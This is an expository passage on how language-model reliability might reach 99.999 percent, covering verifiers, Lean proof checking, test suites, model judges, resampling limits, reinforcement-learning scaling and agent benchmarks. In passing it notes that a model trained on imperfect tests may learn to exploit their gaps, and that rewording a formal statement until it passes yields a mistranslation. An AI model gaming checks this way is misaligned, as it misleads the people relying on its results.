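When failures cluster, one repair can remove many errors at once. Kim and colleagues suggest using the inputs their search found as extra training data or to guide safeguards, but they didn't test this. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on the same idea, mainly from other researchers' published results.

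They concede that no fixed list of repairs can cover every kind of failure in open-ended use, because new tasks and tools can always produce new kinds. They are optimistic about what they call a patch, a deployment with settled tasks, data, tools and standards, such as reviewing one type of contract under one country's law. Within a patch, they expect failures to fall into a small number of recurring kinds, each treatable with one targeted measure. They suggest planning for about 50 kinds of failure but fewer measures, since one tool can deal with several kinds.

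Ordinary software can reduce some errors without a larger model or a vote over more sampled answers. The clearest example is arithmetic. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, accuracy rose from 20.1 to 61.5 percent when the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it. The remaining errors were mostly misunderstandings of the problem. Software can also make badly formatted answers impossible by blocking every token that would break the required format.

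A calculator would also correct gpt-oss-20b's error on two sevenths of 84 and Gemini's on 35 × 43. It wouldn't help Qwen with the sugar and water problem, because Qwen used the wrong calculation. Errors grouped under one label can also have different causes. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that two error types account for 86 percent of failures on HumanEval, but one of them, the assertion error, means only that the program failed a test, which can happen for many reasons.

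A bigger difficulty is that the gains are too small. The calculator roughly halved the errors on GSM-Hard. Removing every failure involving 2/7 would cut gpt-oss-20b's errors on the juggling problem about fivefold, which is less than the tenfold cut needed for one more nine. For planning, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that fixing the m most common of C kinds of failure removes a share ln(m)/ln(C) of the errors. One large catalogue of model failures has 17 kinds. By this formula, fixing five of them removes 57 percent of errors, fixing ten removes 81 percent, and fixing 16 removes 98 percent. A 2,000-fold cut requires fixing all 17, and each fix must catch nearly every failure of its kind. The formula is approximate, and rare kinds may matter less than it implies, but fixing failures by kind suits a team trying to gain its next nine much better than one that needs three more.

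The rare kinds of failure are also the hardest to find. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the rate they use for planning, finding five more kinds requires examining about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires examining about 220 times as many. They based that rate on the final totals of a few published catalogues because nobody had tracked how quickly new kinds appear within a single deployment.

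## Whether answers can be checked more reliably than they are produced

Targeted repairs remove only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. A verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects an answer, doesn't need the failures to be known in advance, because it checks each answer. It can also reject an error that the model makes on every attempt, which voting can't do. Verifiers are most useful when checking is easier than answering. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying them together to check the result takes a fraction of a second.

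Suppose a model is right with probability p. A verifier accepts right answers with probability c and wrong answers with probability f, its false acceptance rate. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The same result is simpler as odds. Before the check, the odds of a wrong answer are (1 − p)/p, and the check multiplies them by f/c. A model that is right 98 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 49. Five nines means odds of 1 to 99,999, so f/c can be at most about 1 in 2,000. If this model gives 100,000 answers, about 2,000 will be wrong, and a verifier that accepts every right answer can let only one of those through.

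For the same final reliability, a more accurate model needs a less strict verifier. If the model is 90 percent accurate, the verifier can pass at most 1 in 11,000 wrong answers. If the model is 99.9 percent accurate, it can pass 1 in 100. Two verifiers in sequence can also replace a single stricter one. If each passes 2 percent of wrong answers and their errors are independent, together they pass 1 in 2,500.

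### The price of a strict check

Strict verifiers tend to reject some right answers too. If a verifier rejects half the right answers, it can pass only about 1 in 4,000 wrong answers, and more than half of all questions get no answer on the first attempt.

The operator can leave those questions unanswered, which lowers the error rate but also the share of questions answered. OpenAI's model similarly gave no answer to the sixth problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American interviewed two members of the team and presented the missing answer as a major step toward reducing hallucination.

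Alternatively, the model can try again when the verifier rejects an answer. A model that is right 98 percent of the time needs only about two attempts per accepted answer, even if the verifier rejects half of the right ones. If all questions were equally hard, retries wouldn't change the error rate among accepted answers, because every attempt would have the same odds of being right and of passing the check.

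But questions differ in difficulty. The model in the earlier voting example, for instance, always fails on 1 input in 1,000 and makes random errors on about 1.9 percent of attempts at the rest. Its verifier accepts every right answer and has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accepting a wrong one, independently on each check.

| Attempts allowed | Questions left unanswered | Wrong answers per 100,000 given |
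|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.095% | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 40 |
| No limit | 0% | 101 |

A second attempt corrects nearly all the random errors. After that, almost every remaining question is one the model can't answer, so further attempts mostly give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. With no limit on attempts, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to every one of these questions, and reliability falls back to 99.9 percent, the same limit as voting. A sensible operator would stop after two or three attempts and decline to answer.

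In practice, a verifier's mistakes may also repeat. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the verifier always judges it the same way, retries don't raise the chance that the answer is accepted, because the verifier either accepts it on the first attempt or rejects it every time.

### Proof checkers

The strictest verifiers in wide use check mathematical proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small program called the kernel to check every step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classifies proof checkers as oracle verifiers, which never accept a wrong solution.

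Proof checking used to be too slow for most research. Translating a proof into a formal language can take months or even years, according to *Scientific American*. Models now do much of this work. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of agents that formalised 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation, and all the resulting projects passed Lean's checks without placeholders for missing proofs.

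OpenAI has tried this on new mathematics. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results that a model found, each with a Lean proof. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the release notes cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

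Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others by 10 October, though they consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total. Keeping only the formalised results would be a form of abstention, and it would discard many correct results along with the faulty ones.

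### Proving the wrong statement

A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement may not match the paper's claim. This mismatch is the main way a false claim gets accepted. A faithful translation of a false claim can't be proved, so if Lean accepts a proof, the translation must have changed the claim. The procedure's false acceptance rate is therefore the share of false claims that are mistranslated into statements that can be proved.

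Retries are also risky here. When a claim is false, a faithful Lean translation of it can't be proved, so an agent that keeps rewording the translation until Lean accepts a proof will end up with a mistranslation.

Formal statements don't always match the claims they are meant to express. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a preprint about the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The preprint argues that parts of the proof don't match their Lean versions. For example, an estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation, found that its most common problem was errors and imprecision in matching statements. Sometimes a claim that should have been proved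 appears among the assumptions instead.

The October release had similar problems. According to Signal Desk, several mathematicians told The Verge that the Lean code did not consistently match the papers. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Some statements are much easier to check than others. One of the October papers claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The formal statement is nine lines long and takes the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. A reader can check those nine lines without reading the 199-page paper. A statement that relies on dozens of new definitions takes far more work to check, because an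 error in any of them can change its meaning.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) has the original paper's author do this checking. It lists each assumption in the formal theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the paper, so the author can confirm them one by one without reading the Lean proofs. Formalising one paper took about 26,000 lines of Lean. The procedure can also expose human errors. On another paper by the same researchers, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

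Other systems leave the comparison to a language model. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a judge model compares the Lean statement with the original twice, once directly and once after translating it back into ordinary language. The system first removes any comments from the code, because they might describe what the translating model meant to write instead of what it wrote. Even with these sensible precautions, the procedure is only as strict as the judge. To take claims from 98 percent accuracy to 99.999 percent, the translation and the judge together could let through at most 1 in 2,000 wrong claims, and it isn't clear that any system is close to that.

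### Test suites

Most software has no formal proof, so programmers run it on a set of chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass such tests. They used the original tests in HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were correct. About a quarter of the wrong programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, passed the original tests.

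One exercise was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained no decimals. The tests often missed errors like this. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises studied, and on 128 of 321 in a second set called MBPP, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed were correct.

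A test suite that passes a quarter of wrong programs cuts the errors of a 98 percent reliable model about fourfold, to 0.5 percent. This adds 0.6 of the 3.3 nines needed to reach five nines (99.999 percent). The one-quarter figure comes from one small model, and a stronger model's mistakes could be easier or harder to catch, but the tests would have to pass about 500 times fewer wrong programs to reach that level.

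### Why resampling hits a ceiling

In a paper first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl and colleagues mainly challenge the idea that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until a program passes the tests. They argue that resampling can't reduce the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so an imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how much compute is used for new attempts.

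The verifier formula gives the same ceiling. If a model can retry a task until the verifier accepts a program, the chance that it ends with a wrong program is the share of wrong answers among those accepted, where p is the model's success rate on that task. Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B divide HumanEval into easy and hard tasks. The easy tasks make up 58 percent of the set, and the model solves them 87 percent of the time. It solves the hard ones 13 percent of the time. Under the formula, 4 percent of the programs eventually accepted on easy tasks are wrong, and 63 percent of those accepted on hard tasks are wrong.

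| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program accepted | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Retries produce more correct programs, but they also raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong, from 16 percent with one attempt to 28 percent with no limit. The easy tasks are soon finished, so most of the later attempts are on hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same rise when they measured it directly, though it was steep for some models and gradual for others. They also found that several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

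The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, then in the table, two attempts are best. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, it is better not to use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues likewise calculated that the best number is three or fewer for this model, and that it is zero for nearly every model they studied when the harm is ten times the benefit.

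The argument is sound for repeated attempts against a fixed verifier, but an operator can instead use the same compute to improve the verifier. HumanEval+ exposed the faulty programs by running them on more inputs, which lowers f and raises the ceiling. With a proof checker and a faithful statement, f is close to zero and there is practically no ceiling.

The experiments also used tests written by people, which never rejected a correct program. Developers often have to rely on tests written by a model, which can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. In training, a model rewarded for passing imperfect tests may learn to exploit their gaps.

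### Models judging models

Many answers have no formal statement or test suite, so the only automatic check is another call to a language model. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested how well such checks work with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem, then judged repeatedly whether each one was correct. If several solutions had nearly the same average score, it compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often.

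| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Best-scoring of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Checking beat voting on all four tests, although each score comes from a single run. Checking can find the right answer even when it isn't the most common one, in which case voting fails. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution received an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

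The comparisons help because language models often overlook a mistake unless someone tells them where it is, and the point where two solutions disagree shows them where to look. Zhao and colleagues also found that solutions were easier to check after the model rewrote them in the style of a formal mathematical proof. They describe frontier models' ability to check answers without such help as remarkably weak.

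Zhao and colleagues found that on problems with at least one right solution among the samples, Gemini chose a right answer more often as the number of samples grew. On this point, their results seem to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues think the improvement occurs because a larger pool is more likely to include a right solution that is clearly written. They also collected all the solutions before choosing the best, whereas Stroebl and colleagues accepted the first program that passed. But choosing the best always produces an answer, even when every candidate is wrong.

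The gains are small compared with the target. On MATH, the error rate fell from 14.8 to 6.6 percent, a gain of about a third of a nine, and voting alone had already reduced it to 8 percent.

Newer models are better judges but still accept far too many wrong answers to reach five nines. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges erred about 8 percent of the time when comparing two responses. Accepting or rejecting a single answer is a different task, but a judge with that error rate on both right and wrong answers would raise a model's accuracy from 98 percent to about 99.8 percent while rejecting roughly a tenth of its answers. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because a judge may miss mistakes it would have made itself.

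Judges can also raise false alarms. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Without an expert review of that result, nobody can tell whether the judge or the manuscript was wrong.

### Where the check is strong enough

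The best candidates for 99.999% reliability are tasks where a program can check the answer itself against a complete set of rules. Examples are factoring a number, solving a set of equations, and building a timetable that satisfies a fixed list of constraints. The model can use even an unreliable method to find an answer, because the program rejects any answer that breaks the rules.

Proof checkers extend this to harder work, provided that experts settle the formal statement in advance. Engineers can spend weeks auditing one specification for a chip component, then use it to check any number of proposed designs. The strength of the check is much less certain when each request is written in ordinary language and has to be translated separately into a formal statement.

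Test suites can be strong when a trusted version of the program already exists, because a computer can then generate as many tests as needed. A fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of going undetected after 1,000 random tests, but less than 1 chance in 20,000 after 10,000. Rarer faults need proportionally more tests. For a new program with a few dozen handwritten tests, the measured rates are not nearly good enough for very high reliability.

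Legal advice, medical diagnosis and most writing have no comparable check. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose also lack one. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its model's attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review.

A model or an expert could in principle be a strict enough verifier, but this would be hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a verifier passes fewer than 1 in 2,000 wrong answers, someone would have to give it about 6,000 answers known to be wrong and see it reject them all. A model that is right 98 percent of the time would have to answer about 300,000 questions to produce that many wrong answers. Planting errors would be quicker, but planted errors might be easier to catch than the model's own.

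## Whether reasoning models gain from compute or from method

Developers can also use automatic checks to improve the model itself, by rewarding it during training for answers that pass. This kind of reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Both sides of the argument about compute cite these models as evidence. OpenAI's o1, the first to become widely known, got its gains from a new stage of training. But that stage helped largely because it made extra compute useful, both during training and each time the model answered a question.

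The training method therefore changed at the same time as the compute used for reinforcement learning and the inference compute used for each answer. A better method costs almost nothing to reuse, unlike either kind of compute.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can measure the effect of inference compute by varying how much one finished model writes. They can compare training methods by training copies of the same starting model in different ways, with equal compute and the same limit on answer length. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning compute, they can test copies of a model saved at intervals during one training run.

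The last comparison is difficult because answers get longer as training goes on. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens across training checkpoints. A later checkpoint has had more training and also uses more inference compute, so its extra accuracy can't be attributed to either alone. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing every checkpoint with several token budgets and comparing checkpoints at the same budget.

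### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares a base model with a reasoning model. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did notably better, and that part of the gain came directly from training. But training also let the model make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and these accounted for a much larger part of the gain.

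Ord then asked what further reinforcement learning would bring. OpenAI had launched o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and one against inference compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but both seem to cover a range of about 100-fold. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, training compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later OpenAI chart, which included o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

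Ord takes these straight lines to be the middle of an S-curve. If the curve is logistic, the odds of a right answer grow as a power of compute. Going from 20 to 80 percent accuracy multiplies the odds by 16, while going from 98 to 99.999 percent multiplies them by about 2,000. Ord's figures imply that the second improvement would take roughly 300,000 times the inference compute per answer, or 100 billion times the reinforcement learning compute. These numbers are only illustrations, because they extend the curve far beyond the data and assume that it levels off at 100 percent. Still, longer thinking looks like a poor way to remove random errors. If the errors were random, a majority vote over seven samples would be enough for the same improvement, and voting until one answer led by three would take only about three samples on average.

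In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave an even higher figure, saying that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute. This matches Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, which implies that halving prediction loss takes 2 to the power 20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord's figure is therefore best read as applying to prediction loss, which is a poor guide to the share of wrong answers.

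Scaling up reinforcement learning has been inexpensive despite its slow returns, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might raise the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, he judged that the leading developers were close to that point and that the inexpensive gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over.

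### Turning inference back into training data

Ord's conclusion is less discouraging if developers can use inference compute to train models. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that distillation and synthetic data could keep progress going. A developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains a model to reach them with less reasoning. Users then get some of the benefit of the longer reasoning without paying for it each time.

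*Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) describes one version of this, called context distillation. The model first solves problems, such as eight-digit addition, using detailed instructions and a scratch-pad. The developer then trains the same model to give the final answers directly from a minimal instruction. Because the training answers include the errors made in the first step, distillation can reduce the compute that an accurate but slow procedure needs without necessarily making it more accurate. Strictly checking the training answers could remove some of those errors.

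The LessWrong response also projects that better algorithms will multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together these give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years, even without larger budgets. At that pace, the 300,000-fold increase in the illustration above would take about 9 years and the 100-billion-fold increase about 18.

Another objection concerns what counts as inference scaling. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reserves the term for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a job that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person has not changed, so the extra tokens are not inference scaling under this definition. This is a good reason not to treat every long agent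 run as a sign of worsening economics. It is a weaker answer to Ord's argument about AIME, where the questions stay the same and a chain of thought 30 times as long makes each answer more expensive.

### Which training choices raise the ceiling

Ord inferred the returns to reinforcement learning from company charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured them directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted the average success rate R to the compute C:

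R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited training compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change of method that raises A makes a higher success rate possible, while one that affects only B or C_mid changes how much compute the model needs to approach the same ceiling.

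| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different formula for learning from each attempt (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
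| Generating attempts continuously while training | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little difference |

Some of these choices are hard to classify as either method or compute. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer is a small technical fix, but it raised the ceiling by nine percentage points. Longer answers and larger models also raise the ceiling, but they take more compute per answer. The larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though its pretraining took more compute.

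The effect of a choice also depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the ceilings hardly moved. Within the full recipe, even the more precise arithmetic made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger model. Going back to the DAPO formula gave a similar ceiling but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The improvements therefore overlap, so their separate gains can't simply be added up. ScaleRL still reached the highest ceiling when compared with recipes published by other laboratories.

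With an exponent of about 2, the gap between the model and its ceiling shrinks with the square of the compute near the top of the curve, so cutting the gap tenfold takes only about three times as much compute. But the largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, levelled off near a success rate of 65 percent. Further training with the same setup would still have left about 35 percent of attempts wrong.

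Khatri and colleagues define this ceiling for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Their recipe also wasn't built for very high reliability. Once the model solved a training problem at least 90 percent of the time, they dropped it for the rest of the run. They reported that this raised the average success rate, because the model learns little from easy problems. But to go from 98 percent to 99.999 percent, a model would have to keep training on those problems.

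### How many steps a model can carry out

The clearest evidence that reasoning improves reliability comes from a task that requires almost no ingenuity. In the running-total experiment described earlier, models received one word per turn. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list for which a model could look up and add the numbers correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table below assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that models never correct themselves.

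| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Best without written reasoning | about 6 | 1 in 27 |

Size did not make up for the lack of reasoning. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, could not get past about six steps when it had to answer immediately. Asking models to write out their working let them complete significantly more steps without any new training, so this part of the gain came from inference compute alone.

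Reinforcement learning seems to have added more. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, whereas R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. The two differ in both training and answer length, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The extra compute also had to go into one continuous chain of thought. Majority voting only marginally increased the length of the lists that models could handle. When a model must total 50 numbers without any working, the right total is presumably seldom its most common answer, so a vote would seldom select it. A long chain of thought splits the task into steps that the model can already do well, much as MAKER split the Hanoi puzzle into separate calls.

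Even so, how a system organises long reasoning matters as well as how long it reasons. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) compared methods that divide reasoning into rounds, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with no additional training. Its own method significantly outperformed ordinary generation. An existing method, Delethink, passed only the last stretch of text from each round to the next. *Reasoning Cache* suggests that this may often be too little for the model to make further progress on hard problems.

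### Trading inference for a larger model

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can either pretrain a larger model or use more compute on each answer from a smaller one. Snell compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The larger model takes about 14 times as much compute to train and to run per token, so with the smaller model, the developer can use the compute saved for extra attempts, revisions or searching.

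How much compute this leaves for each answer depends on how heavily people will use the model. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token and answering takes two. If the smaller model will process as many tokens in use as it did in pretraining, it can apply about 53 times its normal compute to each answer. That multiple falls to 18 if the model will process ten times as many tokens, and rises to about 400 if it will process a tenth as many.

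Snell found that extra inference was generally a better choice than a larger pretrained model on easy questions, or when the model would get little use, but that the larger model was better on harder questions with heavy use. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so heavy use is normal for them. For a model that is right 98 percent of the time, most questions are easy, but the remaining errors may be concentrated on the hard ones, where the larger model was the better choice.

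Much larger trades are possible when an automatic check can pick out the right answer. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, took up to 10,000 samples per problem. On one set of programming contest problems, the share that Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02 to 7.1 percent. With enough samples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a single attempt by GPT-4o on every task that had an automatic check. These results count a problem as solved if any sample is right. Stroebl and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion because their tests sometimes accepted wrong programs.

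### When failures fall exponentially

Under the right conditions, extra inference provably makes failures exponentially rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a verifier checks every answer without error. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is one half, 17 attempts bring that chance below 1 in 100,000. Each further tenfold reduction in that chance takes the same number of extra attempts.

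A similar proof works without a verifier if the model can compare answers. The system draws N answers and runs a knockout tournament, in which the model compares each pair K times and the majority choice goes through. This can fail in two ways. There may be no right answer among the N, which has probability (1 − p)^N. Or a right answer may lose to a wrong one in one of the log₂ N rounds. If the model prefers the right answer with probability q on each independent comparison, and q is above one half, a standard bound on majority votes limits the risk in each round to e^(−2K(q − ½)²). The total chance of failure is therefore at most

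(1 − p)^N + log₂ N × e^(−2K(q − ½)²).

Both terms of the bound shrink exponentially as the number of answers (N) and the number of comparisons per pair (K) grow. For a model that is right 98 percent of the time and picks the better answer 75 percent of the time, four answers and 98 comparisons per pair guarantee 99.999 percent reliability and take about 300 calls. The bound is conservative, so fewer calls would probably be enough.

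As with voting, the assumptions have to hold for each question separately. If a model can never produce the right answer, p is 0 and more compute won't help. If it consistently picks a particular wrong answer over the right one, q is below one half and more comparisons make failure more likely.

Variation between questions also slows the decline in failures, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n attempts fail falls exponentially with n on each question, but the average over the set is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 1 failure in 100,000 would take about 100,000 attempts per question, because the hardest questions account for nearly all the remaining failures.

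Brown found something closer to this slower pattern. The share of problems solved at least once often followed an exponentiated power law, in which the failure rate falls as a power of the number of samples once the share nears 100 percent. Excluding one set of mathematics problems, forecasts from 1,000 samples had an average error of 2.5 percent at 10,000 samples. Some right answers appeared only about once in 10,000 samples, far too rarely to be selected by a vote among the samples.

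### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 show how much performance can change while the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal an agent has to discover without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). A harness is the software that connects the model to each game and controls what the model can see of its earlier work.

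According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of about $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps. It scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The adapter improved Astra's score without additional training or more inference compute. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. The model presumably needed fewer because it could keep its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

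Before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from the same two changes, retaining reasoning and condensing conversations, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July. Training may also have contributed to these gains, if the models had learned to depend on reasoning that the standard harness discards. The models themselves also differed greatly, since the score on the standard harness rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

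The score that rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent measures how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people. It is not a pass-or-fail rate, as MindStudio, a software company, points out, so the rise doesn't mean that errors fell 373-fold. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. A model that always finished but took many unnecessary actions would be perfectly reliable and still score badly. A score of 99.9 percent therefore can't establish that Astra has three nines of reliability, or one failure in a thousand games.

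### Below a 1 percent error rate

None of these studies plots error against compute below a 1 percent error rate. The o3 chart that Ord used ends at about 88 percent accuracy, and Khatri and colleagues' largest run on the smaller model ends at about 65 percent. GPT-5's error rate of one in 9,800 per step is far below 1 percent, but it is calculated from lists on which the model could fail up to a fifth of the time. A few unusually difficult lists could produce the same result without every step having that error rate.

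The choice of formula can also change the success rate that a fitted curve predicts. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual success rate of 100 percent. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 74 percent. The S-curve predicted 64.5 percent in both cases, close to where the run levelled off.

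## Whether reliability has risen with capability

Released models provide a rougher test than controlled experiments. If reliability follows from scale, newer and more capable models should also be more reliable. But developers seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and they also change the training method with each generation, so a clear improvement would be compatible with any of the three positions. A lack of improvement would count against the view that scaling alone makes models reliable.

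### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database.

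Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, simulated faults such as failed logins and broken tools, and harmless format changes such as dates written another way. The agents rated their confidence after finishing. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency (whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs), robustness (how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results).

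Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but they have not become consistently better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. That ability generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it. An operator who wants an agent to decline risky tasks needs this second ability. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which tasks it should decline.

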